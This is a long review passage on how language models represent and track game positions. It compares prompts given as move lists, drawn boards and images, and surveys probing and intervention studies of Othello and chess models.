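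A model can easily rule out some illegal Othello moves from the move history, such as placing a disc on a square that a player has already used. To rule out others, it has to know the colours of the discs along several lines, because a legal move must flip at least one disc. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) sorts illegal moves into six kinds by how much of the board a model has to compute to detect them. If the prompt included the board, the model would not have to work out the earlier flips, but it would still have to trace the lines for its next move.

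### Lists, drawn boards and images

Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, ran 2,310 games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku between seven language models and a program that moved at random. In each game and format, every player met every other five times as first player and five times as second. The prompts showed the game in one of three ways:

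- **List.** The occupied cells of each player, by row and column, such as "1,1; 1,2; 3,2" for the first player and "2,2; 3,3" for the second.
- **Drawn board.** A grid of letters, with "e" for an empty cell.
- **Image.** A picture of the board.

The list groups the cells by player instead of giving them in the order they were played, and it includes the row even in Connect Four, so it is an explicit position rather than a move history, like the other two inputs. The competition therefore compares ways of showing a position and doesn't test whether models can work one out from the moves.

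A player could retry after an invalid move, but was disqualified for making more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or fifteen in Gomoku. The table covers the games between the six models that accept images, with 150 games for each combination. The few remaining games were draws.

| Game | List | Drawn board | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 137 wins, 1 disqualification | 130 wins, 12 disqualifications | 84 wins, 66 disqualifications |
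| Connect Four | 145 wins, 5 disqualifications | 86 wins, 64 disqualifications | 79 wins, 71 disqualifications |
| Gomoku | 120 wins, 30 disqualifications | 43 wins, 107 disqualifications | 10 wins, 140 disqualifications |

Lists led to the fewest disqualifications in every game. The wins don't measure playing strength, since both players received the same kind of input and a win only means that the game ended normally. Missed chances better indicate move quality. In tic-tac-toe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlooked an immediate win on 9% of its valid moves with the list and 21% with the drawn board. It failed to block the opponent's win on 20% with the list and 28% with the drawn board.

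GPT-4 Turbo accounts for much of the trouble with drawn boards in Connect Four. It played in 42 of the 64 games that ended in disqualification, and more than half of the moves it attempted with drawn boards were invalid. The other five models had 22 disqualifications in the 100 games they played among themselves with drawn boards, and none with lists.

Most invalid moves were to occupied cells. A model can check whether a cell is occupied by looking for its coordinates in a list, but with a drawn board it has to count along a row of letters, which is harder when the row has 15. In Gomoku, the random program seldom chose an occupied cell because most of the 225 cells stay empty. The models presumably did so more often because they aimed close to the existing stones, where good moves usually are.

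Tic-tac-toe and Gomoku have the same update rule, yet models given a drawing of the board were disqualified in 8% of Tic-tac-toe games and 71% of Gomoku games. Board size and game length matter a great deal, so a difference between two games can't by itself show the effect of the update rule.

### Rejected moves left in the prompt

After an invalid move, Topsakal and colleagues added the rejected answer and an explanation of the error to the prompt. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires in Games* that a record of a failed move can make a small model more likely to repeat it. The experiment used eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and three games: Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. After each failed move, the prompt showed the same position again, so the model always had the board.

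On average, the record made each token of the failed move about four times as probable. Nearly all of the increase came from having the move in the text, not from the message that it had failed. When models always took their most probable token, they chose 22% of the failed moves that they would not have chosen before the record. The effect was clear in four of the eight models, but Llama 3.2 1B became less likely to repeat a failed move.

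Quoting errors back to the models may therefore have added to the disqualifications in the 2024 competition, although those models were much larger. All three inputs came with the same warnings, so these alone can't explain why lists did better. But they could have widened the gap, because a model that made more errors at first also had more of them quoted back to it.

The same problem could affect models that play without a full board. Gumaan cites results from XiangqiBench, a 2026 test of Chinese chess. When models had only restricted information about the position, one call in three produced a rejected move in failed trials, compared with about one in fifteen in successful trials. Repetition may have caused some of the failures, but a model that has lost track of the board would also make more illegal moves.

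### Go from a move list, with and without the board

The closest thing to a direct test outside chess comes from Go. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LoGos, two language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to choose moves from a numbered move list. They fine-tuned both on 10 million positions analysed by the Go engine KataGo, mixed with general reasoning data, and then applied reinforcement learning.

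On 1,000 test positions, the two models chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.1% and 88.6% of the time. Versions of KataGo that imitate human players scored 67.4% at beginner level and 87.8% at the level of top amateurs and professionals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%. A model can therefore choose strong Go moves from a move list alone, without a list of captures.

LoGos's accuracy fell as games got longer, while KataGo, which reads the board directly, did equally well at every length. In one game against another Go program, LoGos was well ahead for the first 160 moves and lost its lead in the next 40. One of its errors was to answer Black's last move nearby when KataGo preferred a move elsewhere. A player who saw the whole board could make the same mistake, so the game alone doesn't show that LoGos had lost track of the stones.

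Ma and colleagues got better evidence from a second version, which added the current board to the move list as a 19-by-19 array with 1 for black, -1 for white and 0 for empty. They retrained the model with the same procedure, so only the input differed. Accuracy then stayed high even after more than 200 moves, so the board helped in long games, where tracking should be hardest. They didn't train a version on the board alone, and they give no error bars.

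### What the board doesn't solve in Go

A Go model can fail at the calculation that decides captures even when it is given both the move history and the board. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, fine-tuned the smaller LoGos model further, gave it both inputs, and asked it about atari, a move that threatens to capture an opposing group by leaving it with one liberty.

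One test used 1,000 pairs of Go positions that differ in the location of a single stone, so that the same move is atari in one position but not in the other. The model called the move atari in 73% of the positions where it was atari and in 60% of those where it was not. It judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. Its accuracy at recognising real atari fell as the threatened group got larger, from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more.

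To answer correctly, a model has to find every stone in a group and count the empty points around the group. It needs the same calculation to update the board after a capture. If the model is shown the current board, it doesn't have to repeat this work for all the earlier moves, but it still has to do it for the move it is considering. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) includes exercises meant to teach captures, in which a model predicts the Go board after a move.

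### Xiangqi and Othello

In xiangqi, moves are simple to apply to the board because the game has no castling, en passant or promotion, but working out which moves are legal is harder. A cannon captures by jumping over exactly one piece, a neighbouring piece can block a knight, and the two kings may not face each other along an open file.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Xiangqi-R1*, tested models on 2,800 positions, each given both as a text board and as a FEN line adapted to xiangqi. The models had nothing to track, but most still made many illegal moves:

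| Model | Legal first answer | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.2% | 1.8% |
| Doubao-Pro-1.5 | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Doubao-Pro-1.5-Think | 77.2% | 8.3% |
| Xiangqi-R1, first training stage | 92.2% | 19.4% |
| Xiangqi-R1, final version | 95.2% | 18.1% |

Both DeepSeek models did better at chess in *ChessArena*, where their legal-move rates from a FEN were 34 points higher for V3 and 23 points higher for R1. The prompts and positions differ, but gaps this large suggest that an explicit position helps less when a model doesn't know the rules well. Xiangqi-R1 has only 7 billion parameters, and most of its improvement in legality came from the first training stage, which used 5.1 million pairs of boards and moves. The researchers didn't train or test a version that received only the moves, so their results don't show how much the board contributed.

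Othello studies have given language models move histories but not board positions. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on game records and used them to generate new ones. GPT-2's games reached 13% to 71% of a complete game, and GPT-3's reached 41%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict the next move from the earlier ones, and tested whether the next one or two moves they generated were legal.

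The models in the 2025 work have a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. A player with no legal move has to pass, but no word means "pass", so a reader has to reconstruct the board to notice the missed turn. After a pass, a reader can no longer tell who placed a disc from whether its number in the list is odd or even. Neither study includes a version with the board, and Gumaan's Othello prompts always include it, so this research has no direct comparison of the two inputs for Othello, where one move can flip several discs.

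### Keeping notes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game, but it requires similar tracking. Two to five players see each other's cards but not their own, and build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. Each clue identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a player's hand, so if a clue identifies only the second of two cards as red, the first can't be red.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested models from 2025 under several conditions. In one, the game software listed the remaining possibilities for every card on each turn. In another, the model had to work these out and write them down, and it received its own notes on the next turn. Each model played 40 games per condition, ten for each number of players. The average score fell without the software's deductions:

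| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| o3 | About 1.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | About 2.1 |
| o4-mini | About 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 3.7 |

The models' notes were often wrong. o4-mini judged both sets, scoring Grok 3 Mini's notes at 0.46 and its own at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. o4-mini also had the larger loss, but two models are too few to establish a link.

The two conditions differ in more than the supplied information. The prompt with the software's deductions also contained strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. In the other condition, the model had to write more on each turn and also received its previous reasoning.

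In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues removed only the list of possibilities for each card from the Hanabi prompt in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a collection of planning and strategy tests. Over ten runs of one five-player deal, Grok 3 Mini's average score rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4. The list clearly didn't help much there, but the prompt still included what each player had learned directly from clues, so the model had less to track than in the condition with notes.

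### Harder updates and the value of a board

Of these competitions, only the one run by Topsakal and colleagues changed nothing but the inputs, and all of its inputs were positions. Ma and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of a move list with and without a board, and they found that adding the board clearly helped in Go. The Hanabi result also suggests a benefit, but the instructions changed too.

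This is too little evidence to tell whether a board helps more when the update rule is harder. Go has harder updates than chess, but it also has longer games and a larger board, and models' training data probably contains less of it. Ma and colleagues also measured move quality, because nearly every empty point in Go is a legal move, while many of the chess results concern legality.

Othello would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could give a model the same game records twice and ask for the colour of the disc on a given square, once under the real rules and once under a variant in which discs never flip. The notation, board and game length would be identical, so a gap in accuracy would mostly reflect the flipping. The model would be less familiar with the variant, which could make the gap too small. The researchers could then test how much keeping track of flips matters for play by having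 the model choose moves under the real rules, with and without being shown the board, and checking whether the board helps most in positions where many discs have flipped.

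## Board representations inside models trained on moves

A model that receives only moves could track the board internally or rely on patterns in the move text. Its answers are often not enough to determine which, because an illegal move can result from a wrong internal board or a misapplied rule. Toshniwal and colleagues tested board tracking by prompting models for a piece's location. Other researchers have used probes to look for the board inside small Othello and chess models.

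### How a probe works

At every move, each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers, 512 of them in the Othello model described below. To train a probe for the square d4, a researcher runs the model on many games, saves the list after each move and labels it with what was on d4 at that point, which an ordinary game program can work out. The probe learns to predict the label from the list, while the model itself stays the same. A linear probe gives each possible label k a score,

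$$s_k = w_k \cdot x$$

where x is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights. It then picks the label with the highest score.

A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it can find patterns that a linear probe's weighted sum misses. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may compute the board position from moves that the activations merely store. A linear probe is much less able to do this, so an accurate linear probe is better evidence that the model computed the position.

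Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. In Othello, a probe that always answers "empty" is right about 53% of the time. An untrained model with random weights is a harder baseline, because some information about the moves still passes through it, and linear probes can read about 73% of squares from it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses an even stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A model could match that baseline using only which player moved on each square, so only accuracy above it reflects the tracking of flips, which is the hard part.

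Even a very accurate probe shows only that the model's activations contain information about the board. The model may never use that information to pick a move. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the model's moves change to match that board.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello move lists. Nothing in the input of this model, Othello-GPT, says that the squares form a grid. The researchers trained one version on about 80% of 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They then checked whether the model's most probable next move was legal in new games, and trained probes to tell black, white and empty squares apart:

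| Model | Illegal moves | Lowest linear probe error | Lowest nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorised games can't explain the model's 0.01% error rate. Li and colleagues picked one of Black's four possible first moves in Othello, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained a new model. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

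The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained models than on the untrained one, so the probes probably didn't compute the whole board themselves. If they could, they should have been able to do so from the untrained model's activations too.

To intervene, the researchers chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They made these edits at the last move, from a middle layer through the final layer, because later layers otherwise restored the original disc. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N most probable moves should be those N. The score counts the illegal moves among the model's top N plus the legal moves missing from them.

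Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both judged against the edited board. Each wrong inclusion goes with a wrong omission, so errors come in pairs and at least 94% of the cases had none after the edit. On 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, and the model can't have learned its answers for those boards from any game record.

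### Labelling discs "mine" and "yours"

The linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most about 75% using the black and white labels.

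Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc belongs to the player to move when

$$c \times t = +1$$

If the activations hold this product, a probe has to multiply it by t again to recover the colour. A linear probe can't do that, because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but it can still find the empty squares. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%, close to the accuracy of the black-and-white probes. The relative code also suits the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

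The new labels made interventions simpler too. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, with no step-by-step search. This cut average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc the same way cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The researchers also found a linear code for the discs that the latest move flips, which at first seems odd because an eight-layer transformer can't apply up to 60 updates one after another. The code affects the model's moves. When the researchers subtracted it for one flipped disc, the model's predictions mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

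Later work supports the main finding. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the linear probe achieves 92% of the possible gain over a baseline that ignores flips, so most of its accuracy on the hard squares comes from actual tracking of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) finds that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tests seven kinds of language model, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that they recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. In *MetaOthello* (2026), models learned several variants of Othello at once, some with different flipping rules. Linear probes could read the board in each variant, though somewhat less well than in models trained on one game.

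The board representation also has more structure than 64 separate probes would show. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and its contents as two parts that combine the same way across the board. A probe of this kind in *From States to Dynamics* reads 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary linear probe, and has 58% as many parameters.

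### Chess models trained on human games

The Othello results came from the model trained on random games. Interventions had worked poorly on the model trained on championship games, so a clear board representation might require artificial data. Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* tested another explanation, that the championship model had seen too few games. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models read PGN one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character.

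Chess probes have 13 labels, for an empty square and six kinds of piece on each side. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each model, along with that of a probe for player skill:

| Model | Legal moves | Squares read correctly | Skill read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers | 99.8% | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, untrained | | 75.0% | 70.2% |
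| 16 layers, untrained | | 74.7% | 69.3% |

An accuracy of 99.6% per square means an average of about one wrong square in every four boards. If the errors were scattered at random, 77% of the larger model's boards and 56% of the smaller one's would be entirely correct. Both models make legal moves much more often than that. Either many of the errors are on squares that don't matter for the chosen move, or the probes make errors on boards that the models represent correctly.

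To test whether the models use their board representations, Karvonen picked a piece that a model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, without changing the PGN. Without the edit, only about 41% of the models' moves were legal on a board missing that piece, mainly because they kept trying to move it. With the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves and 90.4% of the smaller one's were legal on that board. The edits also blurred the representations of nearby pieces, which may account for some of the remaining errors. Choosing the best strength for each edit separately raised the share of legal moves to about 98%.

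The skill probe had to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. Here, too, the models use what the probe reads. Karvonen computed the difference between a model's average activations in games by strong and by weak players, and added or subtracted it while the model played Stockfish at its lowest level. These are the scores over 5,000 games, with a draw as half a win:

| Model and start of game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
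|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random moves, the skill probe classified 99.4% of games as played by weak players. Editing Karvonen's larger model to represent higher skill then more than doubled its score, so imitating weak players caused much of its poor play. This supports Carlini's suggestion that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved fewer puzzles after absurd move histories because it was predicting the moves of weak players. But the larger model still scored well below its normal level after the edit, and the rest of the drop may have come from losing track of pieces or from unfamiliar positions.

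### Same board, different answers

If a model relies on an accurate board, it should treat the same moves as legal however the game reached that board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They first argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of board tracking. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a model that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board at all, plays legally in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

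Their compression test takes two Othello games that reach the same board. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one game, and checks whether the model also accepts each of them after the other. A move counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. One disagreement is enough to fail. Two further measures check whether the model separates boards that really are different:

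| Model | Same board treated alike | Claimed differences that are real | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model passes the test, so the objection doesn't apply to the model behind the best probe results. The championship model scores zero, but the test is hard for any model of human play. Such a model should give different probabilities after different histories, even when they lead to the same position, because earlier moves contain clues to the players' plans and skill. A legal but unlikely move could be just above 1% after one history and just below it after the other, even if the model represented the same board both times.

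A second test avoids this problem by counting only illegal moves. The model plays out a game, and with some probability the testers replace its chosen move with another legal one. Without replacements, both models played only legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of random replacement, 66% of the championship model's games were fully legal, and at a 10% chance only 5% were. At least 97% of the synthetic model's games remained fully legal. A 1% chance puts at least one replacement into about 45% of 60-move games, so a single unexpected move was usually enough to cause an illegal one.

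The championship model therefore plays legal moves mostly in positions like those it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues conclude that legality and probe scores can both overstate how coherent a model's board is. For this model, the nonlinear probe's error of 9.4%, or around six wrong squares per board, was already a sign that its board might be incoherent.

### One board or many small rules

Another dispute is about how Othello-GPT works out the board position. In 2024, researchers who analyzed the model's internals found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, although they couldn't rule out that it also has one general procedure. In the nine-move game shown earlier, one of these local rules might be that if Black has just played c5, with white discs on d5 to f5 and a black disc on g5, then d5 turns black. A person would learn one rule for flipping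 and apply it along every line.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree to each neuron to find these rules. The tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts when the neuron is active. According to *From States to Dynamics*, the neurons that check whether a move would trap opposing discs are mostly in layers 5 and 6.

A model that uses local rules could still have an internal board, since the rules could be how it computes one. The neuron work describes a two-step process in which the model updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. For a model with only eight layers, applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best available method.

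A model that relies on a collection of local rules would do worse in unusual games than one that uses a general procedure, which works equally well for any arrangement of discs. The local rules can have gaps wherever the training games contained too few examples. Championship games cover far fewer arrangements than random games, which would explain why the championship model performs so badly after unexpected moves.

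### Do wrong boards cause illegal moves?

Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy drops near the end of the game, which suggests that Othello-GPT represents the board less accurately then. Li and colleagues, using nonlinear probes of moderate size, found that accuracy also varied with the time since a square last changed. It was highest when the square had been in its current state for a while, and lower just after a change or long after one.

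*From States to Dynamics* reports a 7.1% probability of at least one illegal move by move 58. This probability is cumulative, so it would rise during a game even if the risk on each move stayed the same. It works out to roughly 0.13% per move. The model also generated 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 of them contained no illegal moves.

Late in the game, a less accurate board representation also doesn't necessarily lead to more illegal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct set of legal moves increasingly often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the board representation in late positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model does use it there. The probes may lose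 accuracy because the model no longer needs to track every square, or because it can't compute them all.

Unmarked passes are a better place to look for a link between errors in the board representation and illegal moves. Othello-GPT's move lists omit passes, and a model that missed one would swap "mine" and "yours" for every disc. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the model's top prediction was illegal in only 34 of 58,992 positions overall (0.06%), but in 1.33% of positions after a pass. This increase would be expected if mixing up the players' discs leads to illegal moves, although positions after a pass could be harder for other reasons. The rate after a pass is still low, which means the model usually accounts for the pass correctly.

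The most direct evidence comes from chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each on games in UCI notation, and then tried to provoke them into illegal moves. An opponent played White and made only legal moves, chosen in one of several ways. The table shows how often a model trained on the next move in 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move at some point in the game:

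| How White chose its moves | Familiar opening | After 20 random plies | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | About 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| To make the board probe as wrong as possible | About 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% |

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but each of the 24 models failed against at least one opponent. The Lichess model failed more often when games started with more random moves, which agrees with what Vafa and colleagues found in Othello.

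The last row is surprising. If illegal moves came mainly from a wrong internal board, an opponent that aimed to spoil that board should have caused many of them, but it caused fewer than an opponent that moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity also checked the illegal moves from these games against the board that the probe read at the time. For the Lichess model, 81% of them were illegal on that board too.

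Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little or no causal role in most of their models. That seems to contradict the intervention results, but the probes read different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. In Karvonen's smaller chess model, edits worked best at the fifth of eight layers, where 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after an edit to that layer alone. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer, the model's move is largely determined, and the board in its activations may no longer affect it. A probe on a middle layer might show a closer link between errors in the decoded board and illegal moves.

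The same point weakens another part of their case. They found that the changes to the last layer that would most improve the board reading are almost at right angles to those that would most improve the move prediction. But two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Training the models to output the board along with the next move made little difference to how often the models failed, but the board again came from the last layer.

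Game length affects these models mainly at the limit of their training. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable just beyond that point, especially those trained on large datasets to give equal probability to every legal move. A procedure that simply updated a board should not fail there. Walker and Lyons's networks, which learned to output the full position, also broke down at lengths that were rare in their training data.

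A cleaner test of the link between errors in the model's internal board and illegal moves would use positions from ordinary games. It would group them by whether a middle-layer probe correctly decodes every square that determines whether the model's chosen move is legal, then compare the illegal-move rates of the two groups. If the rates were similar, giving the model a board would do little to prevent illegal moves, because the model would be failing to apply the rules.

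### Probing a general language model while it plays

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's models were trained only on game records. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, probed two general language models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, without any chess training. Each model received a PGN and an instruction to think step by step and find the best move. The paper is mainly about how changing one word can alter the recommended move, but the work required a way to read the board.

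Modenbach trained 737 linear probes for each model, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. The positions came from random legal games, balanced so that guessing would be right about half the time:

| Model | Least accurate probe | Median probe | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 76.0% | 88.7% | 98.9% |

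These figures aren't comparable with Karvonen's, because most squares in an ordinary position are easy and the balanced test removes that advantage. They suggest that both models hold a good deal of information about the board. It is less clear how much tracking that takes, since a probe could do well at the f3 question just by detecting whether the text "Nf3" occurs. Modenbach doesn't compare the probe accuracies with an untrained model or a simple text search, and doesn't edit the board to see whether the recommended move changes.

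In a published example from the same experiment, the model began its answer by listing the pieces after 18 moves by each side, and the list had several errors. It put White's knights on b7 and d6, but one knight had moved from d6 to b7 and the other was on h3. It put black bishops on e4 and f5, where a single bishop had stood before reaching g6. It also left out White's queen, which had never moved.

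The model added pieces on the arrival squares given in the SAN record, but it often failed to clear the squares they had left, which SAN doesn't include. It also missed pieces that didn't appear in the record. The model recommended b5 in one version of its answer and Nc5 in another. Both moves were legal, so a test that counted only illegal moves would have found no errors.

None of the models in Modenbach's experiment receives a FEN, and a probe's results would mean something different if one did. When a probe finds a board in a model trained only on moves, the model must have computed it from the moves, because the board was never in the input. If the model has just received a FEN, the probe may find little more than a copy of the text. Researchers who study models that read positions therefore probe for something other than the board. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the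 Prism of Chess* (2025) probes the 270-million-parameter model from Ruoss and colleagues, which reads FEN, for concepts that human players use rather than for the pieces.

A useful experiment would give general models the same positions as FENs and as PGNs, and probe their middle layers for the board state. If the probes were much less accurate with PGNs, that would be a clear reason for a model to play better from FENs. If they were equally accurate with both, any difference in play would need another explanation, such as how familiar the format is.

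### Why small specialists can do better

Probes could read the board almost perfectly from inside a model with 25 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 could write out the right position in only 5% of *ChessArena*'s blindfold conversations. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A probe gets credit for each correct square, but a written FEN may have to be right in every field. If a model got 99% of squares right and its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 64 right only about half the time. Wen and colleagues mention PGN2FEN, a benchmark that scores exact positions in this way, on which general models also fail in long games.

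Training explains much of the remaining difference between chess-trained models and general language models. Karvonen's models learned only from the text of chess games, where a more accurate internal board made the next character easier to predict. Game records are a small part of a general model's training text, and representing a chessboard doesn't help with most of what it learns. Hwang and colleagues similarly think their models lack substantial knowledge of chess.

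Specialists also get their input in the form they trained on. Karvonen's models always continue a PGN, whereas the general models in *ChessArena*'s blindfold tests had to work from long conversations. Specialists lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar games, as the tests with random moves show. And gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general model, made very few illegal moves when it could continue a PGN, so broad training doesn't prevent a model from tracking a game well.

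Finally, the board in a model's activations can differ from the board it writes down. A specialist predicts the next move directly from its internal board and never has to describe it. A reasoning model often writes the position out first and then works from its own text, so an error in that text can carry over to the move even if the model's middle layers held a more accurate board. Modenbach's probes and the written example are consistent with this, but the probe accuracies are averages over many games, and the paper doesn't report what the probes decoded for that position. Researchers could check this in any model with open weights by decoding the board at the moment the model starts to write and comparing it, square by square, with the board the model writes.
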